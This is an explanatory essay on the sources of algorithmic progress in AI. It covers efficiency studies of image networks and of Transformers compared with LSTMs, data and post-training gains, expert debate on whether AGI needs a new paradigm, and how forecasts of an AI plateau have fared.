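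Whether the Transformer counts as a breakthrough or a small gain depends on how broad the comparison is. It replaced the LSTM, but both are neural networks trained by backpropagation, so someone comparing deep learning with older kinds of AI could call the change a refinement.

### Image recognition after AlexNet

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained well-known image networks and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet. By 2019 the best needed 44 times fewer than AlexNet had, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law would have made chips 11 times more efficient.

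| Network | Gain over AlexNet | Gain over the previous best |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 4.3× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet (2017) | 11× | 2.6× |
| ShuffleNet (2017) | 21× | 1.9× |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 25× | 1.2× |
| EfficientNet (2019) | 44× | 1.8× |

If every doubling counts equally, GoogLeNet accounts for 39 percent of the gain and the other four networks for 5 to 25 percent each. No single network produced most of the gain, and each combined several ideas.

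The measurement is sensitive to details unrelated to network design. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training pictures. If its training had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30× instead of 44×. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that sets how much each training step changes the parameters. This often raised measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, as much as most of the new networks in the table did.

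The comparison also starts from AlexNet, so it shows only how people improved on that landmark model. Hernandez and Brown thought new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than ways of achieving existing ones with less compute.

### A smooth curve for language models

Ho and colleagues made a similar estimate for language models. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula relating each model's accuracy to its size, training data and date. The compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent range of roughly 5 to 14 months. Even so, they found that growth in compute had improved performance more than better methods had.

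The formula behind the eight-month halving time assumes that efficiency grows by the same percentage every year, so it would produce a smooth curve even if efficiency had risen in a single large jump. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which models could become better at using extra compute, and these fitted the data almost as well. The analysis therefore could not distinguish many small gains from a few that grew with scale.

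Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) describes another problem with the formula, which treats all developers as having equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that the developers with the most compute may also have the best methods, which can distort the estimate. Growth in efficiency might be as much as nine times slower than a comparable study found.

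### Taking a Transformer apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put the total gain implied by Ho's estimate at about 22,000× and tried to find where it came from. They published their results in November 2025 and later revised them. The figures given here are the revised ones unless noted.

Researchers started with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative one. They then measured how much more compute each altered model needed to reach the same loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word.

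| Change | Gain by itself |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each block of layers instead of after it | 1.87× |
| A newer rule for adjusting parameters (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67× |
| A newer way of encoding word order | 1.44× |
| A newer activation function, a formula applied inside each layer | 1.17× |
| A newer schedule for the size of adjustments | Under 1.05× |

Gundlach and colleagues then reversed several changes at once to recreate an early Transformer. Based on the separate results, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted 21.7-fold difference in efficiency, but the measured difference was 7.9-fold.

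Dividing 21.7 by 3.55 gives about 6, and so does dividing 7.9 by 1.33. At this scale, the move from the LSTM to the early Transformer therefore accounts for a gain of about 6× in both the predicted and the measured totals. Almost all the shortfall comes from the small refinements, which together improved efficiency much less than their separate results suggested.

Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car would run terribly, perhaps worse than the Model T did, because its other parts were designed for a different engine. Testing every part this way would exaggerate how much each new part contributed.

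### An advantage that grows with compute

A gain of 7.9× leaves most of the 22,000× unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes to see how the gap between the two changes with scale.

In both designs, loss falls towards a floor of about 1.9 as compute, C, increases. The part above the floor is proportional to C^−0.067 for the LSTM and C^−0.089 for the early Transformer. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, the Transformer needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.089), or C^0.75, so its advantage grows as C^0.25. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies that advantage by about 1.8. The study represents a 2023 training run with 1.3 × 10^22 operations, six or seven tenfold increases beyond the small test models. Those increases turn a sixfold advantage into one of a few hundredfold, and Gundlach and colleagues' own extrapolation gives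 352×.

Gundlach and colleagues found one other change whose value grew with scale, a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most extra compute on a larger model. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found, with a model called Chinchilla, that developers should increase the training text about as fast as the model. With ten times the compute, Kaplan's rule makes the model 5.4 times larger and the text 1.9 times longer, while a formula fitted to Chinchilla's results makes the model 2.8 times larger and the text 3.5 times longer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the new rule had improved compute efficiency by 3.7× by 2023, which agrees with the 2× to 4× that Ho and colleagues had calculated.

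The remaining changes add 2.6×. Much of that appears to be an allowance of 2×, based on other researchers' results, for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word. The total is about 3,360×. Because the gains multiply, their shares have to be worked out from logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of total |
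|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 2.55 | 72% |
| Better balance of model and data | 3.7× | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 3.53 | 100% |

The first two rows make up 88 percent of the total.

The top row supports the view that progress comes from breakthroughs. One new architecture contributed far more than all the refinements, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may also depend on finding new architectures. The second row fits this view less well, because Chinchilla changed the balance between model size and training data without changing the underlying method.

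People who think progress comes from steady improvement can reply that the Transformer brought only about a 6× gain at the scale of the experiments. The rest of its 352× gain appeared because engineers kept building faster chips and larger data centres. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods might have brought only about a 20× gain at 10^16 operations, while a decade of Moore's law brought 32×. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) makes a similar comparison from the study's first version. Better methods had brought a 21,400× gain by 2025 with the actual growth in compute, but would have brought 155× if compute had stayed at 10^18 operations.

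Both replies are correct because the gain required the architecture and the compute together. In oil refining, too, an invention and its later refinement each contributed to savings that neither could have produced alone.

The growing advantage also complicates forecasts. If developers invent nothing and keep training the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer on ever more compute, their methods will appear to become 63 percent more efficient every year relative to an LSTM. They won't improve at all relative to an ordinary Transformer, because the study assumes a constant 2× advantage over it. A forecaster who saw only the first figure might mistakenly credit the gains to a stream of new ideas and expect it to continue.

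### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The Transformers in the scaling experiments had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs were about as small. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the result for 2023 extrapolates the trend by a factor of about 100,000. Nobody has tested the result by training an LSTM at close to that scale.

Small errors in the slopes can therefore change the total gain a great deal. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer slopes by 25 percent in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The Transformer's share varies less, from about 63 to 78 percent if the other gains stay at 3.7× and 2.6×.

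Other studies of scaling give only partial support. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers also improve faster with scale than LSTMs in speech recognition. But in 2022, Bansal and colleagues found little difference in how several translation designs scale, including a Transformer-LSTM hybrid. LSTMs may also look worse than they should because researchers have spent years learning to train large Transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs.

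The supposedly fixed gain from mixture-of-experts models may also grow with scale. Forethought cites two studies that found gains of 7× at 10^22 operations and 20× at 10^20, both increasing with scale. If the assumed gain were 7× instead of 2×, the Transformer's share would drop to about 63 percent and mixture of experts would account for about 21 percent. There would then be two important design changes instead of one, but still not many small ones.

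The study covers only pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and it stops in 2023. Its estimates of the gains from better data come from other research. It also counts only arithmetic operations, so it leaves out many changes that make training more reliable or use chips better. Some of the components with the smallest gains in the table may have been necessary to train large models at all.

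### Tuning against new designs

New designs often look better than they are because their inventors compare them with poorly tuned versions of the old ones. Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom showed this for language models in July 2017. They used an automatic search to find good settings for the ordinary LSTM and for newer designs, including one that a computer had devised. The tuned LSTM beat the newer designs on standard tests.

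In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues similarly tested many published modifications to the Transformer in the same code and found that most did not meaningfully improve performance. Several of the exceptions were minor changes or had been developed in that code, which suggests that some gains depend on implementation details. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found that papers proposing a component reported much larger gains than later papers that tested it alongside others.

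By 2021, Transformers seemed to be replacing convolutional networks, the family that includes AlexNet, in image recognition. Zhuang Liu and colleagues responded in 2022 with ConvNeXt. They started with a standard convolutional network from 2015 that labelled 76.1 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly. Updating only the training methods raised this to 78.8 percent, and a series of small design changes then raised it to 82.0 percent, compared with 81.3 percent for a Transformer of similar size. However, several of those design changes imitated Transformers.

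These studies are good evidence that the existing design a new one has to beat can itself be improved. Researchers repeatedly underrated an existing design because nobody had put as much effort into improving it as into the new ones. This is close to breakthrough bias in the strict sense, although the studies compare present performance and are not forecasts.

But the Melis result would have been a poor guide to the LSTM's future. Google's researchers had published the Transformer, which would replace the LSTM, only a month earlier. Someone who concluded that careful tuning would keep the LSTM ahead would have shown incumbent bias. Gundlach and colleagues based their LSTM largely on the recipe that Melis and colleagues recommended, so poor tuning of the LSTM is a less likely explanation for the Transformer's lead in their small-scale tests.

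### Better data

Patel and Han (2026) directly tested the effect of data in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and gave them ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 operations, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a 12.0× gain, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave 3.7×.

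The experiment starts with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so the Transformer itself may still have brought a large gain. The experiment supports the view that later changes to the networks were fairly small. The data improved through better extraction and filtering of web pages, which counts as refinement under the definition used for refrigerators.

Here too, the gains did not fully multiply. Patel and Han report that changing the recipe and the text together improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0× and 3.7× gives about 44×. They describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because adding their separate effects predicts the test scores well, but this doesn't guarantee that the savings in compute multiply.

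Data quality may also matter less for large models. A small model has limited capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought mentions a study in which filtering helped at small scale but eventually did harm as compute grew. Patel and Han also suspect that better recipes mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, an effect they couldn't observe with their small models.

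*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) breaks down the fall in the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2. The original cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, while nanochat, a program that Karpathy released for training small models, matches its performance on a set of tests for $73. The post suggests that this 600-fold saving might consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning methods, 2.5× from software that uses the chips more efficiently, and 8× from better data. These are guesses by someone who says he has never trained a language model, but they show how a huge saving can come from several smaller gains.

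Company secrets make the public record incomplete. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates progress shared across the industry from methods specific to one firm. It compares an older Google model with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which reached nearly the same performance with about 50 times less compute, and attributes the improvement about equally to shared progress and to firms' own methods. Those methods could be inventions, better data or careful tuning. Nvidia made Minitron by shrinking a larger model and training the result to imitate it, so the comparison probably overstates the gain by leaving out the compute used to train the larger model.

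*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as saying in 2025 that leading companies frequently find gains of about 1.2×, sometimes about 2×, and occasionally about 10×. It takes about 13 gains of 1.2× to equal one of 10×, so which kind matters more depends on how often each occurs, and Amodei didn't give numbers for that. If the gains were measured separately, they may also overlap, as those from the Transformer's components did.

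### Gains after pretraining

Since about 2024, much of the improvement in leading models has come from post-training, the training that follows pretraining. It includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to correct answers. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. If these industry analysts are right, studies of pretraining explain little of the progress in this period.

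Post-training seems to produce larger single gains than most changes to the Transformer did. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Davidson and colleagues that individual techniques usually produce gains of 5× to 30×. It also estimates a gain of about 10× on some mathematics and science tests from early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Outsiders rarely know how much compute companies use for post-training, so these figures are rougher than the ones for pretraining. For all training combined, Epoch AI guesses a gain of 10× a year, with an 80 percent range of 2× to 50×.

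Even estimates based on actual models can be badly wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a similarly capable model, and used about a fifth as much training compute. If that fivefold gain recurred every month, training would become 244 million times more efficient in a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median gain of about 10× a year from direct comparisons between models, with individual results from 2× to 400×, and calls the method quite unreliable.

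Reinforcement learning may depend on scale, as the Transformer did. A model has to solve some problems by chance before training can reward it for solving them, and Forethought reports that small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. Epoch AI thinks that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2. Someone who had the idea in 2019 and tested it fairly might well have concluded that it didn't work.

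## Does AI need a new paradigm to keep advancing?

Most researchers who think AI needs a new paradigm accept that current methods will keep improving, but doubt that those methods will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Experts disagree widely about whether current methods will get there, and Sarma and colleagues note that even people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

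### Who expects what

Anthropic's Dario Amodei puts the most trust in scaling. In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, he stood by a hypothesis from 2017 that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic inputs, such as computing power, data and training time. In 2025 he wrote that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). The paper also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as "confident we know how to build AGI".

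Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that developers must push scaling as far as it will go, because it will be at least a key part of AGI and might be all of it. But he thought AGI would probably also take one or two more breakthroughs as important as the Transformer.

Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that the "age of scaling" was giving way to an age of research. He soon added that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. His new company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $8 billion, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* The approach he is looking for may be close to the current one, since Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that the company's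 first product might be a language model.

Others think language models are the wrong starting point. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told Patel in September 2025 that these models learn to imitate people instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. Yann LeCun left Meta to found a rival company, AMI Labs. He told Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that today's models are useful, but answered "Absolutely no" when asked whether they would lead to human-level intelligence. In *Deep Learning* (2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that deep learning might be approaching a wall. In 2025 he was still urging researchers to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit facts and rules.

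These people's confidence is weak evidence because most of them have companies that will profit if they are right, and Gamble's firm has invested in LeCun's.

### What AI researchers think

In the most widely quoted survey, by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76 percent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. TechSpot took this as a sign of growing scepticism, though a single survey can't show that opinion has changed.

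The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67 percent worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research. About a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. 55 percent chose reasoning, and 31 percent chose robots and other AI with a physical body. If the share who chose AGI was in the same range, the 76 percent is based on roughly 150 to 260 people, and random error would be 5 to 7 percentage points either way. A bigger worry is that people with strong opinions about AGI may have been more likely to choose the topic.

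People with different views could also give the same answer. Hassabis could answer "unlikely" because he expects to need one or two more breakthroughs, and LeCun because he would start again with a different approach. Someone who expected scaling and routine refinement to be enough could also answer "unlikely" if they doubted that scaling alone would work. The result shows that most respondents doubted scaling alone would be enough, but not how many expected a new paradigm.

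Another answer suggests that many did. Of the respondents who chose reasoning as their topic, 62 percent estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. However, researchers who specialise in symbolic AI had an obvious reason to choose that topic.

AAAI ran its study between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new, and more recent publications don't update it. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,260 researchers, but their answers were collected in June and July 2024, and the paper focuses on risks and benefits. Sarma and colleagues describe another large survey, from 2023, whose median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. That was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, so opinions in this field can quickly become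 outdated.

### The case for scaling

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, combines three trends from the past decade. Each year, a dollar has bought about 1.5 times as much computation as the year before, companies have spent about 2.5 times as much on computing hardware, and better methods have made training about 3 times as efficient. Together, these multiply "effective compute" by 11.25 a year, which the report rounds down to 10. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion.

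The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues give a rough idea of what this would achieve. The part of a Transformer's loss above its floor was proportional to C^−0.089, where C is compute, so ten times the compute reduces it by about 19 percent. If effective compute grows tenfold every year, that part of the loss halves about every 3.4 years. Loss is only loosely related to how much useful work a model can do. But because it falls predictably with compute, developers can estimate what a larger model will gain before they pay for it, which nobody can do for an idea that doesn't exist yet.

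Spending can't keep growing this fast for long, though. Ten years of growth at 2.5 times a year would turn $100 billion into about $950 trillion, several times world economic output. If spending stayed flat, effective compute would still grow by 4.5 times a year, and halving that part of the loss would take about 5 years. If developers also stopped finding better methods, halving it would take about 19 years. Anyone who extends the trend is therefore assuming a steady supply of new ideas, even if each is small.

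Sutton made the best-known historical argument for scaling in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He observed that researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, which helped at first but later held back progress. General methods that could use more computation eventually performed far better. In chess, programs that searched huge numbers of moves beat programs designed around human understanding of the game, and something similar happened in Go, speech recognition and image recognition. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so a method that can use more of it keeps improving without a new idea.

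Amodei considers his own hypothesis much the same as Sutton's lesson. But Sutton doesn't think the lesson favours language models, because they get their knowledge from text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another example of the lesson. Both men can appeal to the same history because it supports methods that scale but doesn't show which of them will scale furthest.

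### Running out of text

A typical language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, according to Kiến Thức's account of LeCun's views, *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh*. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that usable public text written by people totaled about 300 trillion tokens, 15 times as much. Under the formula fitted to Chinchilla's results, ten times the compute requires about 3.5 times the text, so 15 times the text would be enough for roughly 150 times the compute. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, developers would run out of public text in three to four years.

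Genewein and colleagues reply that models could train on data they generate themselves, by acting in simulations or in the real world. This already works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. It is less clear how well it would work for tasks like managing a business, where the results of a decision may take months to appear and have many causes.

LeCun concludes instead that a small child has received more data than the language model, almost none of it text. At about 3 bytes per token, the model's 20 trillion tokens come to 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, by LeCun's estimate, receives about 2 megabytes of visual information a second, or roughly 115 terabytes in total.

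The comparison is rough, since much of what a child sees in one second is nearly identical to what it saw the second before. Children born blind also learn to reason. The argument supports training on video more clearly than a new kind of model, because developers could train existing kinds of model on video.

### World models

LeCun argues that predicting video in full detail is the wrong task. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token, but nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move. His proposed design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), converts each scene into a summary and then predicts the next summary, so it can ignore unpredictable details. LeCun explained at Brown University (2026) that a system can use this kind of world model to plan. It predicts the result of each action it might take and chooses the one that brings it closest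 to its goal.

There is some evidence that this works. In 2025, LeCun's former colleagues at Meta trained a JEPA model on over a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could then control robot arms to pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. This is encouraging, but the tasks were simple.

In October 2026, LeCun argued that robots still can't do what a 10-year-old can, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in hours (The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026)). Driverless taxis do carry passengers in several cities, but only within limited areas. The teenager also starts lessons with more than a decade of experience of moving objects, though LeCun would probably say that he wants machines to have this experience too.

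Companies building world models, such as AMI Labs, will also have to compete with future systems based on language models. Language-model developers are training on images and video too, and some robotics companies build their control systems on top of language models.

### Reliability and learning on the job

LeCun has also argued that language models are bound to be unreliable on long tasks because their mistakes accumulate. If a model has a 0.1 percent chance of a fatal mistake at each step, its chance of completing 1,000 steps is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. For 5,000 steps it is less than 1 percent.

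This assumes the model can't recover from a mistake. If it corrects nine out of ten mistakes, its chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 37 to about 90 percent. Modest improvements in error rates can therefore let a model complete much longer tasks, so unreliability alone doesn't show that the design has reached its limit.

Learning after training is a harder problem. The Decoder lists it among the weaknesses the AAAI panel identified, along with long-term planning and the lack of a structured memory of past events. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. The model can keep notes, but an employee who relied entirely on notes would probably improve slowly. Continuing to train the model on new material tends to damage what it learned before.

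Sutskever's main concern is that models generalise much worse than people. He compares them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorised every technique. Another student does nearly as well after 100 hours and is likely to have the better career. Supporters of scaling can reply that wider training should reduce the problem, because fewer tasks will be unfamiliar. Wider training may be enough for many jobs, but it wouldn't give a model the second student's ability to learn quickly.

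It is unclear whether a solution to either problem would count as a new paradigm. Updating a model's parameters every night with ordinary training methods would be a refinement, if it worked. Marcus has argued that language models able to write and run code are already partly symbolic, which would make their success evidence for his approach. The models' developers could just as reasonably say that they gave a language model a useful tool.

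### Many small pieces or a few large insights?

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated a related question in 2008 on their shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights might be enough to build a machine that could improve itself, and that the first project to succeed might leave everyone else behind. He pointed out that human brains are only about three or four times the size of chimpanzees' and have a similar design, yet humans can do far more.

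Hanson replied that innovation in the economy consists mostly of small improvements. He expected an intelligent machine to need a great deal of knowledge and many specialised tools, which different firms would develop and trade, so no single project would get far ahead.

Suppose AGI requires systems 1,000 times as capable as today's. If getting there takes 100 equal improvements, each multiplies capability by about 1.07, so a firm that keeps one improvement secret is about 7 percent ahead of its rivals. If it takes three equal insights, each multiplies capability by 10, so a firm that keeps one insight secret has systems 10 times as capable as its rivals', and governments and competitors have much less warning.

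The evidence since 2008 is mixed. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go without human games, and after three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as support for his view, while Hanson objected that Go is a single narrow task. Language models use a simple general design, as Yudkowsky might have expected. But they depend on an enormous amount of human knowledge, and several companies have built models of similar ability, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

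Even a single large insight may take effect gradually. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, grew as developers used more compute. But large data centres already exist today, so if somebody found a similar idea now, much of the gain could arrive with the first big training run.

Small improvements could also come quickly if AI systems did the research. In Business Today's *‘No one is prepared for the consequences’*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" may come, with AI increasingly driving its own development. A hundred gains of 7 percent would feel sudden if they all came within a year. Genewein and colleagues caution that some limit usually slows such growth, though nobody knows when one would take effect here. Hanson could therefore be right about how innovation works even if progress isn't gradual.

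### How far history helps

Breakthrough bias is not a reason to dismiss LeCun or Sutskever, because someone with that bias can still be right that a particular technology is near its limit. Their arguments should be judged on whether the limits are real.

Most of the proposed limits on language models look more like the supposed limit on optical lithography, which engineers got past, than like the limit on transistor voltage, which held. Developers can reduce error rates, and they choose to keep parameters fixed. The stock of human text is harder to increase, but it limits only training that depends on such text. This doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a way around these limits soon.

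Past verdicts on AI paradigms are a poor guide. According to MIT Technology Review, the field had firmly decided by the 1980s that neural networks were a dead end. LeCun can cite this as a case where most experts dismissed the approach that eventually won, while supporters of language models can cite it as a warning against calling anything a dead end. AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021) suggested that the dominance of deep learning "may be coming to an end", a little over a year before ChatGPT appeared.

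Earlier paradigm changes don't show that another is due. If they arrive at random, the time since the last one doesn't affect the chance of another. Counting only the move from symbolic AI to deep learning gives one change in the roughly 70 years since AI research began in 1956. At that rate, the chance of another in the next decade is about 13 percent. Someone who also counts the Transformer and reasoning models might put the rate at one every five years, which makes the chance about 86 percent. Both figures are estimates of whether a new paradigm will arrive, and one could arrive even if AI didn't need it to keep advancing.

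Even JEPA might not count as a new paradigm. Compared with symbolic AI, both JEPA and the Transformer look like refinements of deep learning.

### What would change their minds?

Each position makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong:

| Position | Evidence that should count against it |
|---|---|
| Scaling and refinement will be enough | Several generations of models use far more compute but gain little on unfamiliar tasks, or a different kind of system matches them with far less data |
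| One or two more ideas are needed | A model of the existing kind learns an unfamiliar job over several months as well as a new employee, with no change in how it learns |
| Language models are the wrong route | Robots controlled by systems built on language models do housework reliably in unfamiliar homes, and world models trained on similar data do no better |

These tests work only if people agree on the terms beforehand. If a robot's control system starts as a language model and then trains on video, LeCun could say it has become a world model. Hassabis's position is even harder to test, because almost any successful system will contain something someone could call a breakthrough. He would need to name the missing abilities and say what kind of change he expects to provide them.

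Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect AGI to take a long time should reconsider if AI completes several-week software projects on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either would be good evidence for Amodei's view, though it might not persuade LeCun, who already accepts that language models are good at coding and mathematics. But AI research is largely coding and mathematics, so language models might help invent their replacement even if he is right about their limits.

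## How have forecasts of an AI plateau fared?

Since 2022, several well-known people have predicted that AI would not improve much more without new ideas. It has kept improving, although some were right that progress from pretraining was slowing. The accuracy of their forecasts depends partly on whether reasoning models, which appeared in September 2024, count as the new idea they had called for.

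### Forecasts from 2022 to 2025

Yann LeCun made one of the clearest forecasts in January 2022, on Lex Fridman's podcast. He said that a model trained only on text, even "GPT-5000", would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object on top of it. By early 2023, GPT-3.5 could answer questions about such situations.

In March 2022 Gary Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which was far better than its predecessors. As Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the essay was about the limits of pure scaling. It gave no date or measurement for the wall, so the forecast is hard to score. He was more specific a few months later, when he offered Elon Musk a bet on what AI would be unable to do by 2029, a deadline that hasn't passed yet. His examples included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and reliably writing 10,000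 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.

Bill Gates told the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* in October 2023 that there were reasons to think GPT technology had reached a plateau, and he doubted that GPT-5 would be much better than GPT-4. He added that he might be wrong. In March 2024 Marcus predicted that there would be seven to ten models at GPT-4's level by the end of the year and "no massive advance". That June, the ARC Prize launched a competition for solving reasoning puzzles, claiming that progress towards AGI had stalled and needed new ideas.

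The best-known reports of a plateau came in November 2024. The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar problems at Google and Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Sam Altman replied on social media that "there is no wall". OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. After GPT-5 disappointed many users that August, the *New Yorker* asked whether AI might not get much better.

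One way to check these forecasts is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI built from nearly 40 benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 126 and GPT-5 scored 150. That 24-point gain is almost twice the gain from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, so Gates was wrong about GPT-5. The index had reached 167 by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so the worries of August 2025 were also premature.

### Did pretraining stall?

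In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that help check the reports about Orion. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, of the company's models before post-training. This is the average of −ln(p) over the tokens in a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower scores are better. On code from OpenAI's own codebase that the company had kept out of training, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that gave every correct token the same probability would get these scores with probabilities of 37 and 40 percent.

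In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. It fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, about as much as the first line falls in three and a half years, so it can't have fallen much between GPT-4 and early 2026.

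The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also infers that OpenAI's progress until late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), he notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

The November 2024 reports were therefore right about a slowdown in pretraining at OpenAI, which lasted about another 15 months. But they did not reflect AI progress as a whole, and anyone who took them to mean that pretraining had reached a permanent limit was also wrong. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) concludes from the same data that pretraining hasn't levelled off. That is true of 2026 but a poor description of the previous two years.

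However, Orion itself may have been an exception. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-4.5 scored about the same as GPT-5.5, which came out 14 months later. Building a larger model seems to have reduced the loss, and progress may have slowed partly because OpenAI then built smaller, cheaper models.

OpenAI attributes the later acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. That explanation doesn't show whether more computing power would have been enough without the research.

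The data have some weaknesses. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not allow for this. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, an equally good model would have a loss of 0.91 / 0.95, or about 0.96, because the same total uncertainty would be spread over fewer tokens. A real improvement of 5 percent would then look like no improvement. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small.

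### Reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model's written reasoning, and the model used more computation to answer because it wrote a long chain of thought first.

The gains were large in mathematics. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, while the full version of o1 solved 74 percent. Running o1 64 times on each problem and taking the most common answer raised its score to 83 percent without further training.

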